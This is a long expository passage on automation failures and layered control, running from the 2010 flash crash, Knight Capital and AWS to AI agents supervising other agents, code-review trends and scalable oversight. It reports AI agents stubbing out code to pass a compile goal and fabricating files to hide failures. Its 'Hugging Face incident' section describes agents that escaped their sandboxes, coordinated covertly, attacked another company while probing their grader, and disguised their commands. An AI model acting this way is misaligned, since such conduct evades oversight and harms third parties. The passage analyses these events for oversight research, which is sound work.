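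FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the official timeline:

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The selling program starts |
| 2:45 | It has sold about 35,000 contracts, and buyers are also disappearing from the market in individual shares |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers pause E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and prices stabilise |
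| 2:51 | The selling program stops |

The pause began without a human decision. It lasted five seconds, which is too short for a person to find out what is wrong, but it stopped the programs from responding to one another's trades and gave buyers time to place orders. According to the official report, quoted in Drum (2010), selling pressure eased and buying interest increased during the pause. The timing strongly suggests that the pause had some effect, but one afternoon can't prove that it ended the fall, because buyers might have returned anyway after such a drop.

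The pause did not affect the selling program, which sped up afterwards because volume was still high. It had sold about 2,700 contracts a minute before the pause and must have sold nearly 7,000 a minute after it to finish by 2:51. The market could absorb this because buyers had come back.

The pause didn't protect individual shares either. Many traders' systems had stopped automatically when prices moved too far, which left few buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

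How much one seller mattered is still disputed. CME, which runs the futures exchange, pointed out that the order made up less than a tenth of the volume while the program was selling. The official report found no manipulation, but in 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing deceptive orders in the same contract that day. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders.

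The selling program followed its user's instructions, so it had no bug to fix. Regulators instead changed the rules of the exchanges, the layer beneath all the traders' programs. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that from June, exchanges had to halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five.

### Knight Capital's old code

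On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost $440 million, by its own first estimate, through a program it had stopped using nine years earlier. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) puts the loss at more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

Knight's system passed customers' orders, called parent orders, to an automatic router, which split each one into smaller child orders and sent these to the exchanges. One of the router's functions, Power Peg, used a running count of the shares it had traded as feedback and stopped once it had filled the parent order.

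Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counting step to an earlier part of the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg. If anyone switched it on again, it would keep sending orders with no way to detect when to stop.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Knight didn't require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

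When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., seven servers worked correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. Over the next 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Another part of Knight's system recorded the orders as complete but didn't pass this information to the router.

Knight's staff had a warning before any of this happened. From about 8:01 a.m., the system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them.

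After the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a huge position building in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen didn't show that limit or sound an alarm when the position exceeded it, and its figures lagged during heavy trading. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where this one came from. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. If the combined total had grown evenly, it would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

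Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency, and its engineers tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. They misdiagnosed it and, as at Three Mile Island, their intervention made the problem worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, but Power Peg was still on those servers too, so those servers began to malfunction in the same way.

The fault was in the router, but Knight had put most of its checks for bad orders in the systems that handled orders before the router did. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what SEC (2013) describes as the agency's first case under a 2010 rule on how brokers control their access to markets.

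### Two programs at Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing and storage to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, its DynamoDB database service in Northern Virginia became unreachable, and many services that relied on it failed. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to two copies of a program that interfered with each other.

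To reach DynamoDB, a customer's program looks up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, which returns the numerical address of a machine. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of such entries for DynamoDB, far too many to update by hand. One program, the Planner, decides which machines each name should lead to. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run in separate locations and write these plans into the directory, so the loss of one location can't stop the updates. The outage happened like this:

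1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use. Then it ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor relied on its earlier check, which was now out of date, and replaced the new plan for DynamoDB's main regional name with its old one.
4. The second Enactor finished and deleted very old plans, including the one that the first had just put into use.
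5. DynamoDB's name now led to no address at all, and the missing plan left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair.

Three Enactors protect against the failure of one, but in this outage the danger came from two working copies. Perrow's argument that safety devices add their own interactions fits it better than it fits Three Mile Island.

| Pacific time | What failed | What engineers did |
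|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | New connections to DynamoDB | Started to investigate |
| 12:38 a.m. | | Traced the outage to the directory |
| 1:15 a.m. | | Got some internal services and repair tools working again |
| 2:25 a.m. | New virtual servers still won't start | Finished restoring the directory entries |
| 4:14 a.m. | The program that manages physical servers is stuck | Limited incoming work and began restarting it |
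| 9:36 a.m. | Automatic health checks are taking working machines out of service | Switched off the automatic removal |
| 2:20 p.m. | | Ended the disruption |

Customers saw only that their requests failed, and AWS's engineers took 50 minutes to find the cause. Some of the engineers' own tools depended on the systems that had failed, so they had to repair these tools before continuing.

Restoring the directory entries took only about a fifth of the total time. AWS's server manager has to renew a temporary claim, called a lease, on every physical server, and during the outage many leases had run out. When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to renew them all, but the renewal attempts took so long that they timed out before finishing.

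Suppose 60,000 servers each request a lease, the manager handles 100 requests a second in order, and each request expires after five minutes. The manager completes 30,000 in time. Every request it reaches after that has already expired, and new attempts join the back of the queue, so the manager stays fully busy but completes no more leases. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers tried several remedies before restarts cleared the queues.

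Customers' virtual servers that were already running kept working normally throughout. They could run for a while without the layer above, as the pneumatic controllers at Port Arthur could hold their last setpoints without the computer.

The customer support site also had a protection of this kind. Its designers had planned for the site to bypass the account-checking program if the program gave no answer. Instead, the program gave wrong answers, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

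AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the timing fault and add checks against bad plans. A company running its website on AWS could do none of this and could, at best, move its work to another region if it had prepared to.

### Waymo's cars in a power cut

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's driverless cars can send specific questions to remote assistance agents, then accept or reject the advice. The agents don't drive the cars or watch them continuously.

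On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks an agent to confirm that it may cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also says that requests for confirmation spiked and created a backlog, and that cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

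According to Waymo's filing with California's Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026), the first traffic signals went dark around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and parked its cars or called them back.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops rather than cars.

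SFCTA also reports that stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency services hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. People outside the system could see the problem but couldn't reach anyone who could act on it.

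Senator Edward Markey later asked companies about their remote staff. Waymo replied in a February 2026 letter that it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and more than 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. The company treats its detailed staffing ratios as confidential. The agents generally answer requests for help rather than watch each car, although Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as "overseeing" the cars.

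A ratio of 43 isn't obviously too high. The 7,000 crossings between noon and the suspension of service averaged about 20 a minute. If each had taken a minute of an agent's time, 20 agents could have kept up on average.

But during a power cut, many cars request help at once. Suppose a quarter of the 829 cars send a request within the same minute and each request takes a minute to answer. Even with 70 agents free, the last car waits about three minutes. In practice, agents also serve other cities and can only answer the types of request they have trained for. Waiting cars can also hold up others. Stanford CIS observed that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so somebody might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately.

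Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That fairly describes the staffing and the slow response, but the rule that made the cars request confirmation was part of the design. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it ran far fewer cars. When hundreds of cars in the same district stop to request confirmation, they can block an ambulance.

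Waymo repaired the layers on either side of the agents. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals sets off an alert. Previously, the company had no alert to show that hundreds of separate requests had the same cause.

### Halts, limits and independent safety systems

Automatic halts suit processes that people can safely stop, such as share trading, which already stops every night. But a halt in the wrong place can do harm. Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* describes the regulators' early suspicion that a slowdown on the New York Stock Exchange had worsened the crash because other exchanges kept trading. The June 2010 rule therefore covered all American exchanges.

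The length of a halt matters too. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of the regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. Halts can also be too frequent. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted trading almost 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds, which made it hard for traders to work out the value of funds that held the halted shares.

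A driverless car can stop safely only in the right place. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says that a truck whose request goes unanswered will make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. This is much better than waiting in a junction, provided the truck can find somewhere to stop.

The health checks at AWS show that protective automation can need a limit. They tested new machines before the network was ready for them, marked them as faulty and removed them. In response, AWS planned to cap how much capacity one load balancer, which spreads requests across machines, can remove in this way.

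A limit works only if it applies after the point where the fault occurs. Knight's checks on incoming orders passed all 212 because nothing was wrong with them. The SEC faulted Knight for not comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. If customers want 1,000 shares and the router has bought 1,000, it shouldn't buy any more. A real check must also allow for orders that exchanges cancel or only partly fill, but its designer doesn't need to know that Power Peg exists. A simple limit gets around the law of requisite variety by stopping many different faults with the same response.

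The limit also has to be enforced automatically. Knight's $2 million limit could work only if someone remembered it and was looking at the right screen. The company already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it knew how to build them. The 2010 rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders above preset financial thresholds before they reach the market.

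Other robotaxi companies told Markey about similar limits. Tesla wrote that its staff can drive a car remotely as a last resort, but that the car's own software then enforces a maximum of 10 miles per hour, which limits the damage a remote operator's mistake can do. Zoox wrote that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available if necessary. A rule like Zoox's might have taken Waymo's cars off San Francisco's streets before 5:55 p.m., but it would also have meant turning away passengers during a power cut.

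In process plants, engineers go further and build a safety system separate from the main controller. It has its own sensors, simple logic and valve or switch, and its only function is to bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. One reason is that the main controller may also supply the readings operators see. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged equipment at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

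Most of the benefit depends on the safety system being truly separate from the main controller. If the controller fails dangerously once in ten years, the safety system fails to respond one time in 100, and the two failures are unrelated, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. But if one controller failure in ten also disables the safety system, perhaps because they share a power supply, an accident happens about once in 90 years.

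Someone also has to keep the safety system working. In December 2005, a gauge stuck while a petrol tank was filling at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. An independent switch should have stopped the flow, but it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The people who fitted the switch didn't know that. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring 43 people.

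A safety switch can stay broken for years without anyone noticing, because the plant rarely needs it. If such switches fail on average once in 50 years, a switch that staff test every year will be broken about 1% of the time. If they test it only every ten years, it will be broken about 9% of the time.

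## AI agents that direct other AI agents, 2023 to 2026

AI agents are useful because they attempt whatever someone asks of them, but this also makes them much harder to test than a safety switch, which does one thing that technicians can check once a year. In March 2023 a programmer released Auto-GPT, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to break a goal into tasks and could start further agents to work on some of them. Auto-GPT often got stuck repeating itself. By 2026 a single engineer could have dozens of agents working on a widely used product.

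### The layers of an agent system

At the bottom is a trained model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. To turn it into an agent, a programmer puts it in a loop:

1. The model receives its instructions and a record of what has happened so far.
2. It produces either a final report or a command, such as an order to run a test.
3. An ordinary program carries out the command and adds the result to the record.
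4. The loop starts again with the longer record.

An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents. Jarred Sumner used this arrangement in May 2026 to translate Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, from one programming language (Zig) to another (Rust). He works for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and owns Bun. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes the work in enough detail to identify each layer:

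| Layer | In the Bun translation |
|---|---|
| Person | Sumner sets the goal, reads outputs and changes the instructions |
| Orchestrator | Workflows in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, divide up files and errors |
| Subagents | About 64 copies of Claude at a time write, review and correct code |
| Tools | The Rust compiler, the test programs and Git, which records changes to the code |
| Trained model | A pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 produces the agents' text and commands |

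The agents all use the same model, so they probably share its weaknesses, whereas the A330's two kinds of flight-control computer are less likely to fail together.

Agents also differ from earlier layers in where their behaviour comes from. Programmers wrote the rules of Knight Capital's router, and anyone at the company could have read them. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that its developers adjust through training, and nobody, including the company that made it, can reliably work out from those numbers how it will respond to a new request.

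Instructions pass between the layers in ordinary language, which each agent has to interpret. When Sumner wanted all of Bun's crates (packages of Rust code) to compile, Claude took this as permission to replace the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. The crates would then have compiled, but Bun wouldn't have worked. As in Wiener's bottle factory example, the agents were achieving the stated goal at the expense of the real one.

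A model writes the report that reaches the top level. What it writes depends on what it has learned to write in such reports, so the report is not a direct measurement of the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or substituting other sources for ones they couldn't reach. A supervisor can instead read the log of commands or test the result, but both involve looking below the top level.

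### The comparison with compilers

Someone who compares agents to compilers can accept all of this. In the best version of the comparison, nobody has to trust the coding agent, because people can test the program it writes as often as they like before relying on it. The finished program stays the same however erratically the agent wrote it, and if the tests are thorough enough, it shouldn't matter what wrote the code. The FORTRAN compiler also surprised the people who built it, and programmers adopted it because the results were good.

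An agent may write two different programs for the same request, so Van Gardner's method of comparing two decks of cards would no longer reveal a fault. But a tester can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the answers, as Yang and colleagues did with compilers. This removes much of the worry about repeatability, but not for agents that act directly. When an agent sends a payment or deletes a file, there is no finished program to test first.

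The comparison is weaker on specification. A FORTRAN user could look up what a statement was supposed to do, but a request in English usually leaves most details open. Someone has to settle those details in tests, and companies increasingly have agents write the tests too. If an agent misunderstands the request, it may build the same mistake into both the program and the tests, so the program will pass.

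Programmers also treat compiler output and agent output differently. When a FORTRAN program was wrong, its author corrected the formula and recompiled, and hardly anyone edited the machine instructions. Teams that use agents usually keep the generated code and make later changes to it, and they have little further use for the original request. Somebody therefore still has to maintain the code, even if fewer people read it.

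The company that trained the model maintains the layer. Many users run into its faults and report them, as they did with FORTRAN. IBM's specialists could correct the faulty section of the compiler, but a model has no such section. Its developer can train it further or change its standing instructions, but either may also change how it behaves in other situations. Users can usually change only their own instructions. For example, Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the stand-ins stopped appearing within hours.

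Only one of the four reasons for trusting compilers, the large number of users, applies well to AI agents. How repeatable and well specified the agents' work is depends on the job, and specialists can't make precise repairs to the agents.

### Bun in eleven days

Translating Bun from Zig to Rust was an unusually good job for agents. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Zig programmers have to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner estimated that the translation would take three engineers who knew the code well a year, and the team would never have spent that long on it. With agents, it took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at Anthropic's public prices.

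It went roughly like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
2. He tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files.
3. Agents translated the rest. One wrote the Rust version of a file, two looked for mistakes and another made corrections.
4. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, and the agents divided these among themselves.
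5. Agents worked through the failing tests until Bun passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

About two minutes into the third step, the agents began to interfere with one another. They shared one copy of the code, and some ran Git commands that set aside or discarded other agents' unsaved work. Sumner had Claude ban these commands in the workflow. For most of the 11 days he watched the workflows, read their output and changed the instructions when something went wrong.

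The most important check was Bun's existing test suite, which was written in TypeScript and so worked equally well on the Zig and Rust versions. It is an example of what Hazy Research calls an oracle, a way of checking results, that remains usable after the layer it checks is replaced. On one Linux system, the suite made 1.39 million checks in 60,624 tests. Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

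The translation added about a million lines, which would take someone a working year to read at 500 lines an hour, so he couldn't read everything himself. He compared much of the Rust with the Zig original and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences. He relied on those agents for the rest. They saw the new code but not the writing agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

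The reviewers caught some subtle mistakes. In one, new code that compiled and looked plausible set a library to close a connection later, then immediately freed memory the library still needed.

But two copies of one model are not two independent reviewers. Suppose each misses 20% of bugs. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss 4%. Now suppose instead that the model can't recognise 10% of bugs at all, and that each copy misses a ninth of the others by chance. Each still misses 20%, but the share that both miss is

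$$0.10 + 0.90 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^2 \approx 0.11$$

A third copy would only bring this down to about 10%.

By 8 July, some eight weeks after the new version replaced the old one in Bun's main code, the team knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Bun ran a necessary step inside a debugging check. Zig runs the code inside such a check in every version of a program, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users get, so the step worked in the developers' debugging version and was missing from the users' version. In another case, an agent left a temporary value in the code, which cut the number of long filenames that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000.

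Nineteen is a small number for a program of this size, and Sumner reports that the next release fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version. He has an interest in these counts, because he was describing his employer's model. There is some outside evidence that the Rust version works. Claude Code has used it since 17 June, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy and concluded that the Rust version was running on millions of devices. Rare faults may take longer to appear, and the team is still looking for them with security reviews and random inputs.

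The Bun translation shows that one engineer can supervise dozens of agents if the right result is already well defined, failed attempts do little harm and the engineer can inspect any layer. A new program has no old version to compare it with. Sumner also supervised the layers below the top one, and he found the stand-ins and the Git problem by looking at what the subagents were doing.

One person can direct more agents at once if each can work alone for longer, as agents now can. According to The Decoder's article *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that the median stretch of work in Claude Code stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

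But an agent that works longer also produces more to check. Suppose an agent works for a time $T$ and checking its work takes a fraction $f$ of that time. Then

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{T}{fT} + 1 = \frac{1}{f} + 1$$

and $T$ cancels out. If $f$ is a tenth, one person can supervise 11 agents, whether each works for a minute or a day. To supervise 64, the person must spend less than a minute checking each hour of work. Longer runs alone therefore don't let a person supervise more agents, whereas cheaper checking does, and Bun's tests made checking very cheap.

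### The case for ordinary management

People already delegate work to others whose minds they can't inspect. The journalist Timothy B. Lee argued from this in 2025 that organisations could control AI agents with much the same methods they use for employees (*Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, Understanding AI).

He didn't mean approving each step. When he tried Claude Code, it asked for permission before running commands, but he often didn't understand what they were for. He soon got annoyed and gave it blanket permission for many of them. He preferred three other methods:

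- An organisation can give each agent access only to what its task requires. This is easier with agents than with employees, because a company can start a new copy for every task and put it in a sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer.
- It can test an agent's code, have an experienced programmer review it, and release it to perhaps 1% of users before everyone else.
- For big decisions, it can require a written proposal that people can understand and criticise before anyone acts on it.

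The last method adds less delay than it might seem to. If an agent designs a factory in five minutes and builders need a year to put it up, a month of review delays the opening only slightly. The review may also improve the design, since a chief executive may not notice a missing requirement until she sees the plans.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that as machines took over manual work in factories, more of people's work became controlling machines. They expect AI to shift more work towards controlling AI. They define control to include audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-outs, as well as people watching a system.

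The history of boilers and process plants supports this. Instrument departments and travelling boiler operators did new kinds of control work, mostly below the top layer. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore suggests that companies will need many people to do the checking and must be willing to pay for them. It is a poor basis for claiming that people need only supervise the top.

### Tired reviewers and competing companies

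Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can do this checking well for long, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's users have to pursue their own goals while judging a fast stream of plans, commands and results. They get used to approving requests and stop looking closely. Over time they also do less of the underlying work, so they become worse at judging it. In one study, experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan stated, and that code was correct if it passed the tests for its separate parts.

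The paper also describes how this could get worse. Companies use people's approvals to train and evaluate models. If tired users approve confident, easy-to-skim summaries, training may produce more such summaries, which makes careless approval more likely. This feedback loop is plausible, but the paper presents it as a possibility and doesn't measure it.

They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Their reply is that a search engine returns something for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They also accept that better tools would help, but argue that no tool can make up for long hours or a reviewer who lacks the necessary knowledge. Among other remedies, they suggest:

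- having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's;
- planting known errors to test whether reviewers catch them, as airports do with pictures of weapons;
- rotating people between work with and without AI;
- giving the review to someone who doesn't benefit from approving the work.

Mitchell and colleagues' evidence on lost skills is weaker than their slogan. Much of it comes from other kinds of automation or from people's accounts of their own experience, and the studies of pilots and colonoscopy doctors leave a lot of doubt about how quickly skills fade. American reactor crews have supervised automation for decades without an obvious decline in skill, though they also train far more than most code reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues largely agree with Timothy Lee about approval requests, and his own experience is a good example of the fatigue they describe. They disagree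 mainly about whether organisations will keep reviewing the finished work carefully.

In a 2024 passage that Timothy Lee quotes, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with several colleagues, warned that organisations might have to "cut back on expensive human verification of AI decisions" or lose to competitors. If a company can produce twice as much by reviewing half as carefully, its rivals may feel they have to do the same, even if their reviewers are conscientious.

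Lee replies that banks, hospitals and aircraft makers could already work much faster with less review, but don't because they would lose more from a serious mistake than they would gain from the speed. This is a good answer for industries where mistakes are visible and the company pays for them, but it is less convincing where other people are harmed or the harm appears years later. Boeing had strong financial reasons to avoid the 737 MAX crashes and still relied on poor assumptions about MCAS.

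### What has happened to code review

Programming is the best place to test this disagreement, because software companies record who reviews each change. In June 2025 a software company told its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of code changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

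The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with further use. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of proposed changes as AI work.

Each reviewer's load doubled, and within months automated reviewers covered more changes than people did. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and people more often approved without comment. If output had fully doubled by then, the number of changes that no person reviewed would have grown nearly sixfold, from 11 in every 100 to 64 in every 200.

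However, the share of changes that developers later reversed or repaired stayed flat, which is evidence for Timothy Lee's view, although the number of such changes must have risen with output. Perhaps the earlier reviews had caught little, the automated ones were working, or some faults hadn't yet surfaced. The company sells customer-service software, so its experience doesn't establish how a bank or a hospital would behave. Conditions were also especially favourable, with no limit on AI spending and developers free to choose how much AI to use. The measure of success was the number of completed changes, which could be just as high if people stopped reviewing altogether.

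Evidence on human review in open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI-related projects at 224 organisations. By the end of the period studied, at least 17% of proposed changes showed traces of AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes without such traces, and the rate for changes with them was typically 8 percentage points lower. But the gap vanished when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so a few very productive people probably account for it. The review rate for contributors classed as "fleet operators", a name that suggests people running many agents, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

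*On Autopilot?* (2026) compares changes that people wrote alone with changes they wrote with AI. Most of the AI-assisted changes closed without an explicit review. When contributors who didn't own the code worked without AI, they waited longer for approval than core members did. With AI-assisted changes they got approval faster than core members, even though a project would normally want to look hardest at contributors who know its code least.

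Figures from AI companies suggest even more pressure on reviewers. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, interprets this as more than doubling a researcher's output, if each line is as useful as before. Others at METR disagree. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic also reported that human review had become the constraint. The figures are self-reported by a company that sells coding agents, and the number of lines is a poor measure of their value. But if the figures are even roughly right, Anthropic's staff either review far more code than before or review much of it less closely.

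### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. It had put the agents in separate sandboxes, as Timothy Lee recommends, and hadn't meant them to communicate with each other or reach the internet.

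But the sandboxes shared a service that supplied software packages, and the agents found a way to leave messages in it. In Simon's terms, this shared component linked parts that were supposed to be independent. Three outside investigators later examined the records and counted about 1,200 agents on this message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

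OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an attack by AI agents in which one agent became an orchestrator, though nobody had appointed it. That agent issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents split these up and passed them on. Of 30 sampled agents, 9 had worked on something that originated with it. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway. One paused over this, after which another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

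The agents were trying to get passing scores on tasks that were often impossible. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to get information about that program. According to OpenAI, none of this improved their scores, so someone who looked only at the scores would have seen no sign of the attack.

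People did see signs elsewhere, some of them weeks earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note for other agents during training | |
| Late May | Reached the internet | A team at OpenAI saw this and the messages |
| 27 June | Were using the message board | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but testing continued |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service | Security staff began to repair it, which also erased the board |
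| 8 July | Set up a new board | |
| 11 July | Began the main attack | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in |
| 19 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in |

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports the June alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. OpenAI had the information, but it hadn't reached the people who could act on it, much like the 97 emails that Knight's staff left unread.

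Even the last step depended partly on the victim, Hugging Face. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

Speed was not the main obstacle, because OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time. Knight had 45 minutes to act, but OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sightings and the attack, and then another eight days before the alert that led it to investigate.

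The incident seriously weakens the argument from ordinary management but doesn't fully refute it. A reader of Timothy Lee's article had objected that a sandbox works only if the agent can't break out of it, and in this case the agents broke out. Lee could answer that OpenAI had chosen agents for their skill at breaking into software, set them impossible tasks and left a shared service within reach. Better sandboxes would have prevented this attack, and most companies don't run such tests. But limited permissions protect an organisation only if its agents can't break through the barriers that enforce them. The agents also differed from human employees, since an employee testing office security would rarely find hundreds of colleagues willing to help break into another company.

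Finding out what had happened was also difficult. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed their own subagents. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model.

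The transcripts weren't fully reliable. In about 7% of them, an agent had disguised commands as different ones, although the examples the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot.

The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could only spot-check. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In one transcript, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change under a harmless description, but the analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second agent look again, and it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

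The investigators didn't catch an analysis agent lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no human could have read so much in the time available.

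## Checking the layers below with machines, proofs and law, 2018 to 2026

The investigators' analysis agents were an example of scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. Researchers had proposed ways of doing this years earlier and already worried that the AI might be wrong too.

### Debate and amplification

In 2018 Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gets AI helpers to answer them, and combines the answers. Developers then train a new model to imitate the person and the helpers as a team, and copies of that model become the helpers in the next round. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes this as automating and amplifying a baseline human judgement.

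Amplification suits questions that divide neatly, which Simon would have called nearly decomposable. Errors can also build up. If each new model keeps 99% of the quality of the team it imitates, then by Williamson's formula for a chain of managers, 82% of the original quality remains after 20 rounds.

In the other proposal of that year, *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested training two agents to debate each other. The agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

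Suppose one agent claims to have added up 1,024 invoices, and its opponent thinks the total is wrong:

1. The first agent gives a subtotal for each half of the invoices.
2. The judge checks that the two subtotals add up to the total.
3. The opponent picks the half it disputes, and they repeat the process with that half.
4. After ten rounds, one invoice is left, and the judge reads it.

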